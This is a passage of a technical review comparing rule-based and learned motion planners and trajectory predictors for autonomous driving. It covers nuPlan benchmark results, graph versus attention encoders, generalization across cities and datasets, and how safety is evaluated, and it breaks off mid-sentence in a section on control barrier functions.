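End-to-end tests mix errors in seeing the traffic with errors in planning. The nuPlan benchmark separates them by giving each planner an accurate map and the true positions of other road users. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it to compare learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule more than twenty years old. IDM computes the ego vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$ and its distance $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

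$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the target speed, $s^*$ a safety margin and $\delta$ a constant. With $a = 1$ m/s², $\delta = 4$, a target speed of 20 m/s and a safety margin of 20 metres, a car travelling at 15 m/s with 40 metres of space ahead speeds up at 0.43 m/s². With only 20 metres, it slows at 0.32 m/s². The rule does not account for vehicles in other lanes.

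IDM scored 77 out of 100 in closed-loop tests with reactive traffic. An image-based planner scored 72. GC-PGP, which plans routes through a graph of lanes, scored 55, and Urban Driver, which uses attention, scored 50. In open-loop tests the order was almost reversed, with 83 for GC-PGP, 82 for Urban Driver and 38 for IDM. The learned planners reproduced a human driver's path well from a recorded position, but in closed loop their small errors accumulated and took them into positions absent from their training data.

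Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It uses IDM to generate 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. PDM-Closed therefore predicts first and plans afterwards, with about the simplest forecast possible. Even so, removing the forecast lowered the planner's overall score from 92 to 86.

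A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned predictor won the 2023 nuPlan competition. Replacing the hybrid's graph-based predictor with a small network that ignored all other road users left the closed-loop scores unchanged and cut the running time from 172 to 96 milliseconds. The choice of predictor couldn't affect how the car drove, because the learned part changed only the path beyond two seconds and the simulator's controller used only the first two. The result therefore doesn't show that graphs are useless for planning.

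PDM-Closed has two advantages that may not carry over to real roads. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's, and the simulator's reactive traffic also follows IDM, so those vehicles stay in the centre of their lanes and are easy to predict. PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes, so it couldn't complete the merge. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a harder set of nuPlan scenes with obstacles, overtaking and jaywalkers. PDM-Closed was still the best planner there, but scored only 42%.

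### Where rule-based planners stand now

The standard nuPlan test has changed little since 2023, so newer planners are easy to compare with older ones. Most of the figures below come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), and the whole-number scores come from Dauner and colleagues. All the figures are closed-loop results with reactive traffic.

| Planner | How it handles other road users | Standard nuPlan test | interPlan |
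|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Attention | 50 | – |
| GC-PGP | Graph of lanes | 55 | – |
| IDM | Follows the vehicle ahead | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| Diffusion Planner | Transformer | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Transformer | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| PDM-Closed | Constant-velocity forecast and rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Gigaflow policy | Pooled sets, trained by self-play | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Chooses between PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive | 94.18 | 54.10 |

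PDM-Closed no longer leads, but a graph or attention alone doesn't explain why other systems now perform better. The best purely learned result comes from the self-play policy, which has no layer for interactions between other vehicles. Mosaic compares a rule-based path with a learned one at every step. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, again assuming constant velocities, and picks the better of those that remain. In 1,118 scenarios, the ego vehicle was at fault in 16 collisions with Mosaic, compared with 25 with either planner alone. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a newer rule-based planner that beats PDM-Closed, and notes that many learned planners still have difficulty matching PDM-Closed's reliability. *MDG* (2025) describes a learned planner that comes close to PDM-Closed without hand-written scoring.

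A graph can also help in training without being part of the encoder. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which scenes a planner should learn most from. A scene's training weight rises with the number and closeness of vehicles around the ego vehicle, the complexity of the nearby map and the risk of a collision. A second graph supplies the distances, lane positions and speed limits needed to compute a reward. In closed loop with reactive traffic, the full method raised the score of the existing Flow Planner from 79.90 to 82.59. In a separate test, the weighting added only 0.46 points. The score rose from 81.61 without it to 81.74 with the measure of crowding and map complexity, and to 82.07 with collision risk as well.

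Yang and colleagues also report 57.25 on interPlan. This score can't be compared with Mosaic's 54.10 because the two sets of interPlan scores differ widely for the same planner. Yang and colleagues report 52.90 for Diffusion Planner, while Le Large and colleagues report 24.71.

### Changing the simulated drivers

The reactive vehicles in nuPlan are a poor test of negotiation. An IDM driver in B's position responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane, so it wouldn't make room for an ego vehicle edging over from the ramp. A planner that correctly predicted how human drivers respond would therefore gain nothing. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses distance, relative speed and difference in heading to select the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle. It replaces these IDM vehicles with learned ones, which can yield, change lanes and steer around obstacles, and lets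 the rest follow their recordings.

The table gives closed-loop scores on a set of difficult scenes.

| Planner | Main method | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| GC-PGP | Graph of lanes | 42.80 | 46.13 |
| RasterModel | Grid encoder | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| PlanTF | Transformer | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Transformer | 68.83 | 75.70 |
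| Recorded human path | – | 68.80 | 85.85 |

Both transformers move ahead of PDM-Closed in score when a learned model controls the simulated traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that the old benchmark favoured rule-based planners and that theirs is fairer. This is plausible, since a human driver's path should not score below a simple rule-based planner. But the new traffic may favour learned planners, because its model also learned from human driving and uses the same kind of diffusion transformer as Diffusion-Planner. On a random selection of scenes with learned traffic, PDM-Closed still scored higher than Diffusion-Planner, at 90.62 to 88.46.

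The results also give little support for ranking graphs and attention in general. GC-PGP is well behind the transformers in both kinds of traffic, but it is older and was trained differently, and its graph represents routes through lanes more than interactions between drivers. No planner in the table has a version that differs only in its encoder.

### What companies say they use

Companies that run self-driving vehicles have published descriptions of their software but few comparisons between encoders. An undated Amazon Science article describes a change of method at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox's predictor drew the scene as a top-down image with about 60 layers and passed it to a convolutional network. One layer, for example, could mark whether a pedestrian was holding a phone. The system predicted up to eight seconds ahead and updated its forecasts every tenth of a second.

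The prediction team was then moving towards a graph neural network that connects all the agents, the static parts of the scene and the Zoox vehicle. It was also working on conditional prediction, which would forecast for the planner how nearby road users would respond to each candidate action. The article's example is a driver who pulls out slightly from a parking space and waits to see whether the car behind makes room. The team expected the graph to produce more natural forecasts, but the article gives no error or collision rates for either network. It also describes the closer link with the planner as work in progress, so the article isn't evidence of what Zoox's vehicles use today.

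Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has used both graph neural networks and transformer-style models to learn driving behaviour, and Bagnell (2024) wrote in *AI Transparency* that the company had pioneered their use. Bagnell put more weight on being able to check the system's internal predictions. If a truck fails to move at a green light, engineers need to know whether it missed the light, misread its colour, or wrongly predicted that another car would run a red light. Engineers can see the last of these errors if the interaction model produces explicit forecasts, whichever encoder it uses. Bagnell also wrote that Aurora's largest improvements came more often from better data than from more sophisticated learning methods.

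Waymo's 2026 material shows a foundation model (a large model that serves several driving tasks) with a sensor encoder, a vision-language model and a world decoder. These names describe what the parts do, and each part could relate road users to each other using full attention, a sparse graph or a mixture. Waymo's scaling study used a plain transformer, but the company's cars may not use that research model.

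A company may choose an encoder because it runs fast on the vehicle's chips, fits its existing code or is easier to check, even if another encoder predicts slightly better. A deployed fleet's safety record isn't enough to identify the reason, because it also depends on the sensors, maps, rules and choice of roads.

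## Testing on new places, other datasets and denser traffic

Most published scores come from test scenes recorded in the same cities and with the same sensors as the training scenes. A predictor can therefore score well partly by fitting traffic patterns specific to those roads. Four things can change when a car drives elsewhere, and each needs a separate test.

| What changes | Example in the merge | Test |
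|---|---|---|
| Location | A similar ramp in a city with no training data | Leave a city or road out of training but stay within one dataset |
| Dataset | Tracks from a drone instead of a car's sensors | Train on one dataset and test on another, with the same history, forecast length and map features |
| Number of agents | A queue with three times as many vehicles as any training scene | Keep the trained weights fixed and report errors by number of agents |
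| Behaviour | The driver of car B stops completely to let the ego vehicle in | Report errors by manoeuvre, or for scenes where simple extrapolation fails |

In theory, a graph should transfer well if its edge rule holds for traffic everywhere. Drivers respond to the car ahead in both Germany and China, so a leader-and-follower rule needs no relearning. A distance threshold transfers less well because it is tuned for particular speeds. Full attention avoids a badly chosen rule, but it has to learn which vehicles matter from the training scenes and may pick up accidental patterns. In dense traffic, averaging and attention can both dilute the signal from truck C, as the worked example showed. A sparse graph avoids this only if it still contains a path to C.

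### New locations

In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained VectorNet on one location in the INTERACTION dataset at a time and tested it on the others. The model predicted three seconds ahead. A forecast counted as a miss if it ended more than a metre to the side of the real position, or more than one to two metres ahead of or behind it, depending on speed.

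VectorNet combines a graph with attention, but it still missed far more often when trained on one part of a Chinese motorway and tested on another. On a ramp, the model trained there had a miss rate of 5.9%, compared with 72% for a model trained on the adjacent main carriageway, although both used the same map. On the main carriageway, the miss rate was 9.6% for the model trained there and 37% for the one trained on the ramp.

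Training on local data didn't always give the best results. On a German roundabout, a model trained on that site's data, only 10,839 cases, missed 45.5% of the time. On the same roundabout, a model trained on about 100,000 cases from an American roundabout missed 42.8% of the time, and one trained on 128,000 cases from an American intersection missed 39.9%.

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, tested the effect of location more cleanly by training AutoBot, an attention model, separately on 10,000 samples from each of three nuPlan cities, with the same sensors and labelling. The Pittsburgh model's error (Brier-minFDE) was 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The Boston model's error rose from 2.2 in Boston to 4.1 in Pittsburgh, an increase about six times as large as the Pittsburgh model's in Boston, even though the architecture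 was the same.

The best choice of edges can also depend on the location, as Mészáros and colleagues found when they held out one rounD site at a time.

### From one dataset to another

Feng and colleagues also converted three datasets to a common format, with two seconds of history and six seconds to predict, and trained three predictors on each dataset. The table gives Brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

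| Tested on | Trained on | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 3.69 | 4.35 |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 3.10 | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Argoverse 2 | nuScenes | 4.50 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 7.38 | 7.16 | 6.89 |
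| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.43 |

The training data mattered far more than the choice of model. Training on nuScenes instead of Waymo data raised the error on Waymo scenes by 4.4 to 5.3, while the three models differed by at most 0.66 in any row. But all three are transformers, so a graph network might have behaved differently. AutoBot, which has 1.5 million parameters to MTR's 60 million, had the highest error when models were tested on the same dataset they were trained on, but the lowest in four of the six tests on a different dataset. This may be because a small model has less capacity to fit the quirks of one dataset.

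The Waymo dataset's size explains only part of its advantage as training data. When Feng and colleagues cut each training set to 30,000 samples, AutoBot's average error on the two unfamiliar datasets was 4.23 after training on Waymo, 4.87 after Argoverse 2 and 5.68 after nuScenes. They attribute the remaining advantage to variety, since Waymo has about twice the share of turns.

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained FJMP, which uses an explicit interaction graph, and three attention models on Argoverse 2, recorded in American cities. They tested them on rounD scenes in which a driver either enters a German roundabout or waits for a car already in it. They also tested versions given brief extra training on rounD and versions trained only on rounD. The table gives minADE in metres.

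| Predictor | Argoverse 2 test | rounD, no local training | rounD, extra local training | rounD, only local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.73 | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| FJMP (graph) | 0.77 | 5.81 | 2.61 | 2.02 |
| AutoBot | 2.32 | 5.00 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| Wayformer | 0.83 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.36 |

FJMP was nearly level with ADAPT and Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but much worse than both at the roundabout. This is evidence against the idea that an explicit graph automatically helps a model transfer, but it isn't strong evidence for attention. FJMP's error was 2.9 times that of its locally trained version, and AutoBot's was 3.0 times that of its own. FJMP also predicts agents in sequence, so wrong edges at an unfamiliar roundabout could cause errors that carry through a whole chain of forecasts. The table has one result per model and training method, and when Schumann and colleagues trained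 on nine different splits of Argoverse 2, FJMP's joint errors varied enough to put it ahead of Wayformer or behind it.

The models could still predict who would yield, despite large errors in position. Schumann and colleagues scored how well each forecast separated drivers who entered from drivers who waited, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Without local training, FJMP scored 0.966 and the attention models between 0.974 and 0.984. Much of the error in metres may therefore come from mispredicting speeds or the curve of the road. However, the predicted probabilities of entering differed from the observed frequencies by 0.42 to 0.50 on average, so a planner couldn't use them to decide how much risk to take.

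#### How the baseline changes the result

The measured drop in accuracy depends on the baseline. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) compared QCNet and Forecast-MAE with EP, a small model (345,000 parameters) that represents tracks and lanes as polynomial curves instead of lists of points. When they trained a version of EP on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo, the error of its single most likely forecast fell by 2 centimetres. When they swapped the datasets, the error rose by 64 centimetres. They concluded that training on the larger Waymo dataset had made the models less robust. This seems to contradict *UniTraj*.

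Yao and colleagues compared each model's error on the new dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on. Their Waymo scenes were easier to predict, perhaps because many of the difficult manoeuvres fell within the five seconds of history given to the model. Compared instead with a version of EP trained on the test dataset, the version trained on Argoverse 2 has 39% higher error on Waymo (1.14 metres against 0.82), and the version trained on Waymo has 26% higher error on Argoverse 2 (1.46 against 1.16). By this measure, Waymo is again the better training set.

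EP transferred better than QCNet from Waymo to Argoverse 2. Its error on the best of six forecasts reached 0.61 metres, compared with 0.70 for QCNet, although QCNet was slightly better on Waymo itself. EP's smooth curves probably helped by leaving out noise that differs between datasets. But Yao and colleagues limited QCNet to 50 agents and 80 map elements because it ran short of memory on the Waymo scenes, and this may have made its forecasts worse. EP also benefited from training on the futures of all agents rather than only the scored one, which cut the rise in error from 84% to 70% with the same polynomial representation.

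Building in the physics of a car is another way to make a predictor less dependent on its training data. In *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a transformer with equations for how a vehicle steers and accelerates, and with training that makes forecasts less sensitive to details of the local map. After training on Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan, the model had a minADE of 0.90 metres on nuScenes, against 1.04 for Wayformer and 1.81 for SMART. This range is wider than the gaps between models in *UniTraj*, but the comparison doesn't include errors on the training dataset, so SMART may be a weaker predictor everywhere. Without the equations or the map-related training, the model's error was 1.48 metres, and much of the improvement from adding them only brought it level with Wayformer.

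#### Predicting transfer from the data alone

*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* trains the same reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tests it on the other 23, which gives 552 transfers. A separate network represents each scene as a point, so that each dataset becomes a cloud of points, and a formula measures how badly one cloud covers another. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the error after transfer (1 would mean that both put the transfers in the same order), compared with 0.62 for average speed alone.

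The measure also depends on which dataset is used to cover the other. Waymo covers nuScenes well, with a divergence of 358, but nuScenes covers Waymo very badly, at 36,602. Some of the high correlation probably comes from easy cases, such as pedestrian recordings, which no one would expect to help with motorway traffic. The study used one architecture throughout, so it shows how much the choice of data matters but not whether another encoder would reduce the losses.

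*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) also holds the architecture and training settings constant, and finds that geographic diversity improves cross-domain generalization more than data volume does. It measures how far 24,988 unfamiliar Argoverse 2 scenes depart from the predictions of a model trained to anticipate traffic, so the result can't be compared with errors in metres.

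### Rare manoeuvres

A low average error can hide failures on rare manoeuvres, because more than half of the trajectories in the main datasets go straight. Feng and colleagues therefore scored MTR separately for each manoeuvre on nuScenes, both after training on nuScenes alone and after training on all three datasets. The extra data cut the error from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns. The error fell only from 2.58 to 2.31 for vehicles going straight, and it rose slightly for stationary vehicles.

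They also sorted scenes by how far a simple extrapolation of the past track missed the real position. With more data, MTR's error fell from 4.52 to 2.97 in the middle group, where the extrapolation was off by 30 to 50 metres. It hardly changed in the hardest group, at 50 to 100 metres (4.25 to 4.20), so adding ordinary recordings may not be enough for the most unusual behaviour.

Sorting scenes by extrapolation error is better at finding sharp turns and hard stops than at finding negotiation between road users. If B's driver makes room by averaging 18 m/s instead of 20, extrapolation is only 12 metres off after six seconds, and the scene is placed in the easiest group. A test of rare interactions would need labels for who gave way to whom. MTR was also the only model in this comparison, so the results can't show which encoder handles rare behaviour better.

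### Whether forecasts depend on the right road users

A model can have an elaborate interaction encoder and make little use of it. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each input contributed to the forecasts of then-leading predictors. On standard benchmarks, the models used only the target's past track, but neighbours did contribute on a task with richer interactions. Learning about neighbours may simply have done little to improve forecasts on the standard benchmarks, which fits VectorNet's gain of only 10 centimetres from including other agents on Argoverse.

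Lu and colleagues made a similar measurement for VectorNet at an American intersection by tracing how gradual changes to each input affected accuracy. For the model trained on the Chinese main carriageway, which had a miss rate of 89%, the target's own track contributed 68%, other agents 28% and the map 4%. For the model trained on the American roundabout, which had a miss rate of 53%, the shares were 58%, 26% and 16%. The two models relied on other agents about equally, so the difference in miss rates probably has more to do with the map. These shares measure how much each input influences a forecast, but they don't show whether the model has learned why one driver yields to another.

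A more direct test is to delete road users from the input. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each of a set of Waymo recordings and mark every road user that influenced how the Waymo car drove. On average, only 13% of road users were marked by at least one of the five. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran the trained predictors again. Since the deleted road users hadn't affected the car, its forecast should have stayed about the same.

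| Predictor | Type | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Average change per scene (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Recurrent network | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| Scene Transformer | Attention | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | Attention | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

The average error barely changed because better forecasts in some scenes offset worse ones in others. The average absolute change per scene was between 26% and 38% of the original error. Most scenes changed little, but in a few the error changed by more than a metre. The attention models' errors changed less than the recurrent model's, though the attention models were also much smaller. The test didn't include a graph network with fixed edges.

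The predictors distinguished between relevant and irrelevant agents to some extent. Across all the models, deleting the relevant agents changed the error by 0.145 metres, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. In some scenes, deleting irrelevant cars produced forecasts that didn't follow the road layout. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models had been using the positions of other cars to infer where the road was, even though they had a detailed map.

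The test is a weaker measure of interaction because labellers only had to mark the car directly ahead in a queue, not a car further up whose braking would affect the Waymo car through the cars in between. In the merge, they might therefore mark A and leave out C. Deleting C should change a good forecast, because A would no longer have a reason to slow down, but the test would count that change as an error. It could therefore penalise a graph for correctly including a path from C to the ego vehicle.

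Changes to training can reduce this sensitivity without a new encoder. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary agents while training a version of MultiPath++, the average change after deletion fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the error on complete scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819. More training data also helped. All these figures are for predictors from 2021 and 2022, and current ones may behave differently.

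Researchers have also altered the road instead of the traffic. If the ramp in the merge bends more sharply, a predictor that uses the map should bend its forecast too, while one that relies on past motion will forecast that the car leaves the road. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, but Not Everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2022) applied this test and found that predictors failed on some of the altered roads. The researchers searched for layouts that would cause failures, which is close to a deliberate attack, so the failure rate on ordinary unfamiliar roads could be much lower.

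### Denser traffic with fixed weights

Graph and attention layers accept any number of vehicles, so a model that uses them will run in denser traffic, but it won't necessarily be accurate there. *Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning for Behavior Generation in Semantic Environments* (2020) calls graph networks ideal for driving decisions because they don't depend on the number or order of vehicles. Its experiments compare them with conventional networks, which do depend on both, so the results can't distinguish the effect of a graph from that of attention. To find out whether a model stays accurate in denser traffic, researchers have to train it at one density, freeze its weights and test it at a higher one.

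Contreras and colleagues tested DecisionPerceiver with increasing numbers of vehicles but retrained it for each density, so their test shows that the design can learn to drive in dense traffic but doesn't show whether a policy trained in light traffic can cope with it. Huegle and colleagues did test lane changes in denser traffic than any training scene, and their graph policy outperformed pooled sets there, but the experiment didn't include attention.

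The deletion test by Roelofs and colleagues also keeps the weights fixed, but it removes agents instead of adding them. The forecasts changed more as the share of deleted agents grew, even though those agents were supposed to be irrelevant. This suggests that the number of vehicles itself affects the forecasts, so adding irrelevant vehicles may change them too.

The clearest tests of attention with fixed network weights come from artificial tasks. Veličković and colleagues showed that attention weights spread out as sets grow. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) identifies a further problem on the same task of finding the highest-priority item. The networks were trained on sets of up to 16 items. Replacing the weighted average with the single highest-scoring item prevents the spreading completely, yet the networks still chose correctly only 36.3% of the time on sets of 4,096 items. Their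 scores contained small errors that depended on an item's class. The top two priorities are rarely close enough for these errors to matter among 16 items, but they often are among thousands.

Methods that sharpen the attention weights, such as the one in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), can counter dilution but won't correct a wrong ranking. A traffic scene has far fewer than 4,096 agents, but a model trained on scenes where one car is clearly the most relevant could make similar mistakes in a queue where five cars are almost equally close.

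Many models limit their input by dropping vehicles, which can make a density test misleading. *PreGSU* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies graph attention to only the 20 agents nearest to the target, because most of its scenes have fewer than 20 others within 50 metres. If 20 cars are queuing closer to the ego vehicle than C, the model receives no information about C. This cap prevents attention from being spread across more than 20 agents, but the forecast still leaves out the cause of the braking. A density test should therefore report how many relevant vehicles the cap removes.

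The merge could serve as a simple test. With the model's weights fixed, researchers could add 10, 20 and 40 cars to the opposite carriageway and measure how far the forecast for A moves. At each density, they would also switch C between braking and holding its speed. With a reliable model, the added cars would not change the forecast for A, and switching C's behaviour would change it as much as it did without them.

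### Graphs against attention

None of these transfer studies changes only the encoder. The roundabout test by Schumann and colleagues comes closest, but it compares complete predictors, and its results give no reason to expect an explicit graph to transfer better. The other studies compare attention models with one another or use a single architecture. None of these experiments compares a graph with attention in denser traffic using fixed weights. The theoretical case for shared edge rules remains plausible, but there is much stronger evidence that the choice of training data matters.

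A controlled test would put several interaction layers into the same predictor, as Daoud and El-Darieby did at one roundabout, and then test each version elsewhere. *COTTA* (2026), which studies transfer from Argoverse 2 to 20,739 scenarios from two South Korean cities, offers a useful design for the second step. It compares an Argoverse 2 model used without changes, one trained from scratch on the Korean data, one retrained in full and one retrained with its encoder frozen. If the graph version did nearly as well with a frozen encoder as with full retraining, and the attention version did not, that would show that the graph encoder's learning about interactions carried over better.

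Until such results exist, a team moving to a new city stands to gain more by collecting local data than by switching encoders. In the roundabout test, FJMP came within 0.6 metres of its locally trained version after extra training with a twentieth of the usual number of passes through the data. The three attention models came within about 0.2 metres of their locally trained versions, and Wayformer did slightly better than its own.

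## Judging safety

DecisionPerceiver finished 500 simulated motorway runs without an early ending, but its true rate of early endings may still be above zero. If each run has a probability $p$ of ending early and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no early endings in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

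For 500 runs, this upper bound is 0.6%. Lowering it to 0.06% takes 5,000 runs with no early endings. If one run ends early, it takes about 7,900 runs, because the bound is then roughly $4.74/n$. Estimates from small nonzero counts are also imprecise. A policy with five collisions in 500 runs has a measured rate of 1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

Running more simulations can't make up for unrealistic simulated drivers. Suppose one real driver in five refuses to make room for a merging car, but every simulated driver yields. A policy that always merges would have no collisions in five million simulated runs but would risk a collision in a fifth of real merges. Adding a few uncooperative drivers to the simulator doesn't help much. If 1% of simulated drivers refuse to yield, 500 runs contain about five merges with such drivers, and five merges without a collision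 are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 45% with those drivers. Running several hundred merges with only uncooperative drivers and reporting that result separately is more informative.

### Prediction error and safe driving

Suppose the ego vehicle will reach the path of a crossing car in four seconds, and the predictor forecasts that the car will have cleared the ego vehicle's lane by half a metre by then. The car is actually one metre further back, so its rear is still in the lane and the two vehicles collide. A 10-metre error in the forecast for another car that is driving away from the junction would make no difference to the ego vehicle.

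Averaged over the two cars, a predictor that makes only the one-metre error has a final error of 0.5 metres and one that makes only the 10-metre error has a final error of 5 metres, but the second predictor is safer. The direction of an error also matters. If the forecast had put the crossing car one metre too far back, the ego vehicle would only have waited longer than necessary. *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) also points out that when road users are very close together, the same prediction error may or may not lead to a collision.

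In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how well prediction error indicates driving quality. They ran eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator built on CARLA that puts crowded traffic on real maps. Each predictor supplied forecasts to two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO treats the forecasts as certain and looks for a velocity that avoids a collision, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty by searching through many possible futures. The driving score averages safety, speed and comfort. For safety, they counted the moments when the ego vehicle came within one metre of another road user, because DESPOT rarely caused a collision. The study therefore links prediction error to near misses and general driving quality, but not directly to collisions.

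ADE on recorded data from the simulator had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner, RVO or DESPOT. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to produce slightly better driving. The correlation was much stronger when Tran and colleagues measured ADE in closed loop, with each predictor helping to drive the car. They estimate that recorded traffic's inability to react to the ego vehicle explains 77% of the mismatch between error on recorded data and driving quality with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT.

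Counting errors only for road users who might affect the ego vehicle's plan also strengthened the correlation, by 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT. This fits the example of the crossing car. But eight predictors are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

Speed mattered as well as accuracy. The table shows driving scores with DESPOT (higher is better) when the planner had to work in real time and when the simulator gave it 10 or 30 times as long.

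| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| Recurrent network, no interactions | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (attention) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (graph) | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |

When the DESPOT planner ran in real time, assuming constant velocity led to better driving than predicting with LaneGCN or HiVT, because a slow predictor leaves the planner less time to search. Most of the gap disappeared when the planner had 30 times as long. LaneGCN did slightly better than HiVT in real time and slightly worse with more time. These differences are too small to show whether graphs or attention work better, and the two models differ in more than their encoders.

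In Waymo's scaling study, prediction errors and simulated driving failures fell together, but the study varied only the scale of one design. Prediction error may therefore be a reasonable way to track progress within a design but a poor way to choose between designs.

### Faulty tracks and missed vehicles

The predictor's input comes from sensors and tracking software, and it can contain errors. Suppose it receives a car's position every tenth of a second for one second, and the latest position is 20 centimetres too far forward. The speed calculated from the last two positions is then 2 m/s too high, which shifts a constant-velocity forecast by about 8 metres after four seconds. Fitting a straight line through all 11 positions reduces the shift to about 0.4 metres, but it also makes the forecast slower to reflect real braking.

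A deliberate attack can get around this smoothing. If the attacker makes the position error grow steadily from zero to 20 centimetres over the second, the car appears to be travelling 0.2 m/s faster than it is. The forecast from the fitted line then shifts by a metre, enough to cause the collision with the crossing car. A learned predictor may be more or less sensitive than a fitted line, so researchers have to measure its response.

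The measurements so far give little evidence of which encoder copes better with noise or gaps in the data. SWIFT's graph and traffic estimate helped under heavy noise, but full attention was not given a comparable test. Tran and colleagues found that including road users with gaps in their tracks in the error score weakened its correlation with driving quality by 0.22 for the RVO planner and strengthened it by 0.16 for the DESPOT planner. This shows how gaps affect the usefulness of the score, but not how much they harm driving.

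In the merge example, the two kinds of encoder can fail in different ways. The table is for a two-layer graph network using the leader-and-follower graph, and one layer of self-attention in which truck C has a score of 2 and the other vehicles have 0.

| Fault | Leader-and-follower graph | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker misses C | No sign of C's braking | No sign of C's braking |
| Tracker misses A | C becomes the ego vehicle's leader | C's weight rises from 0.71 to 0.79 |
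| False car appears between A and C | C is three edges away, so its braking can't reach the ego vehicle | C's weight falls to 0.65, or to 0.42 if the false car also scores 2 |
| Edge between A and C is missing | C's braking can't reach the ego vehicle | There is no fixed edge to lose, but a low score for C has a similar effect |

Missing A is the most dangerous of these faults, because the ego vehicle may try to merge into the space that A occupies. Neither encoder can prevent that. A false car in the lane ahead can cut off the graph's information about C completely, while self-attention loses only part of it. The graph does better if the false car is on the opposite carriageway, where it has no edges to the merge and can't dilute C's signal.

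### Safeguards around a learned encoder

Developers can put a separate safety check between the learned policy and the car's controls. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which such a check can change an unsafe action. Suppose the policy would accelerate into the gap at 2 m/s², but anything above 0.5 m/s² is unsafe. Action masking removes the unsafe options before the policy selects an action, much as the safety module in the SUMO study blocks dangerous lane changes. Action replacement substitutes an action already known to be safe, such as full braking. Action projection makes the smallest change that restores safety, here by reducing the acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

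A mask or a rule-based check can misjudge safety when its assumptions about other drivers are wrong. The two-second collision checks in PDM-Closed and Mosaic assume constant velocities. If A starts braking at 4 m/s², after two seconds it will be 8 metres further back than the checks predict. A stricter check could assume that any car might brake fully at any moment, but it would reject many gaps that human drivers use safely.

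The check also leaves the policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues note that a policy that relies on a safety filter keeps outputting unsafe actions, so they use their filter during training too, to shape the reward and to prevent collisions while the policy adapts to new maps.

### What a barrier function guarantees

A control barrier function limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Let $h(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, with collisions only where $h$ is negative. The condition is

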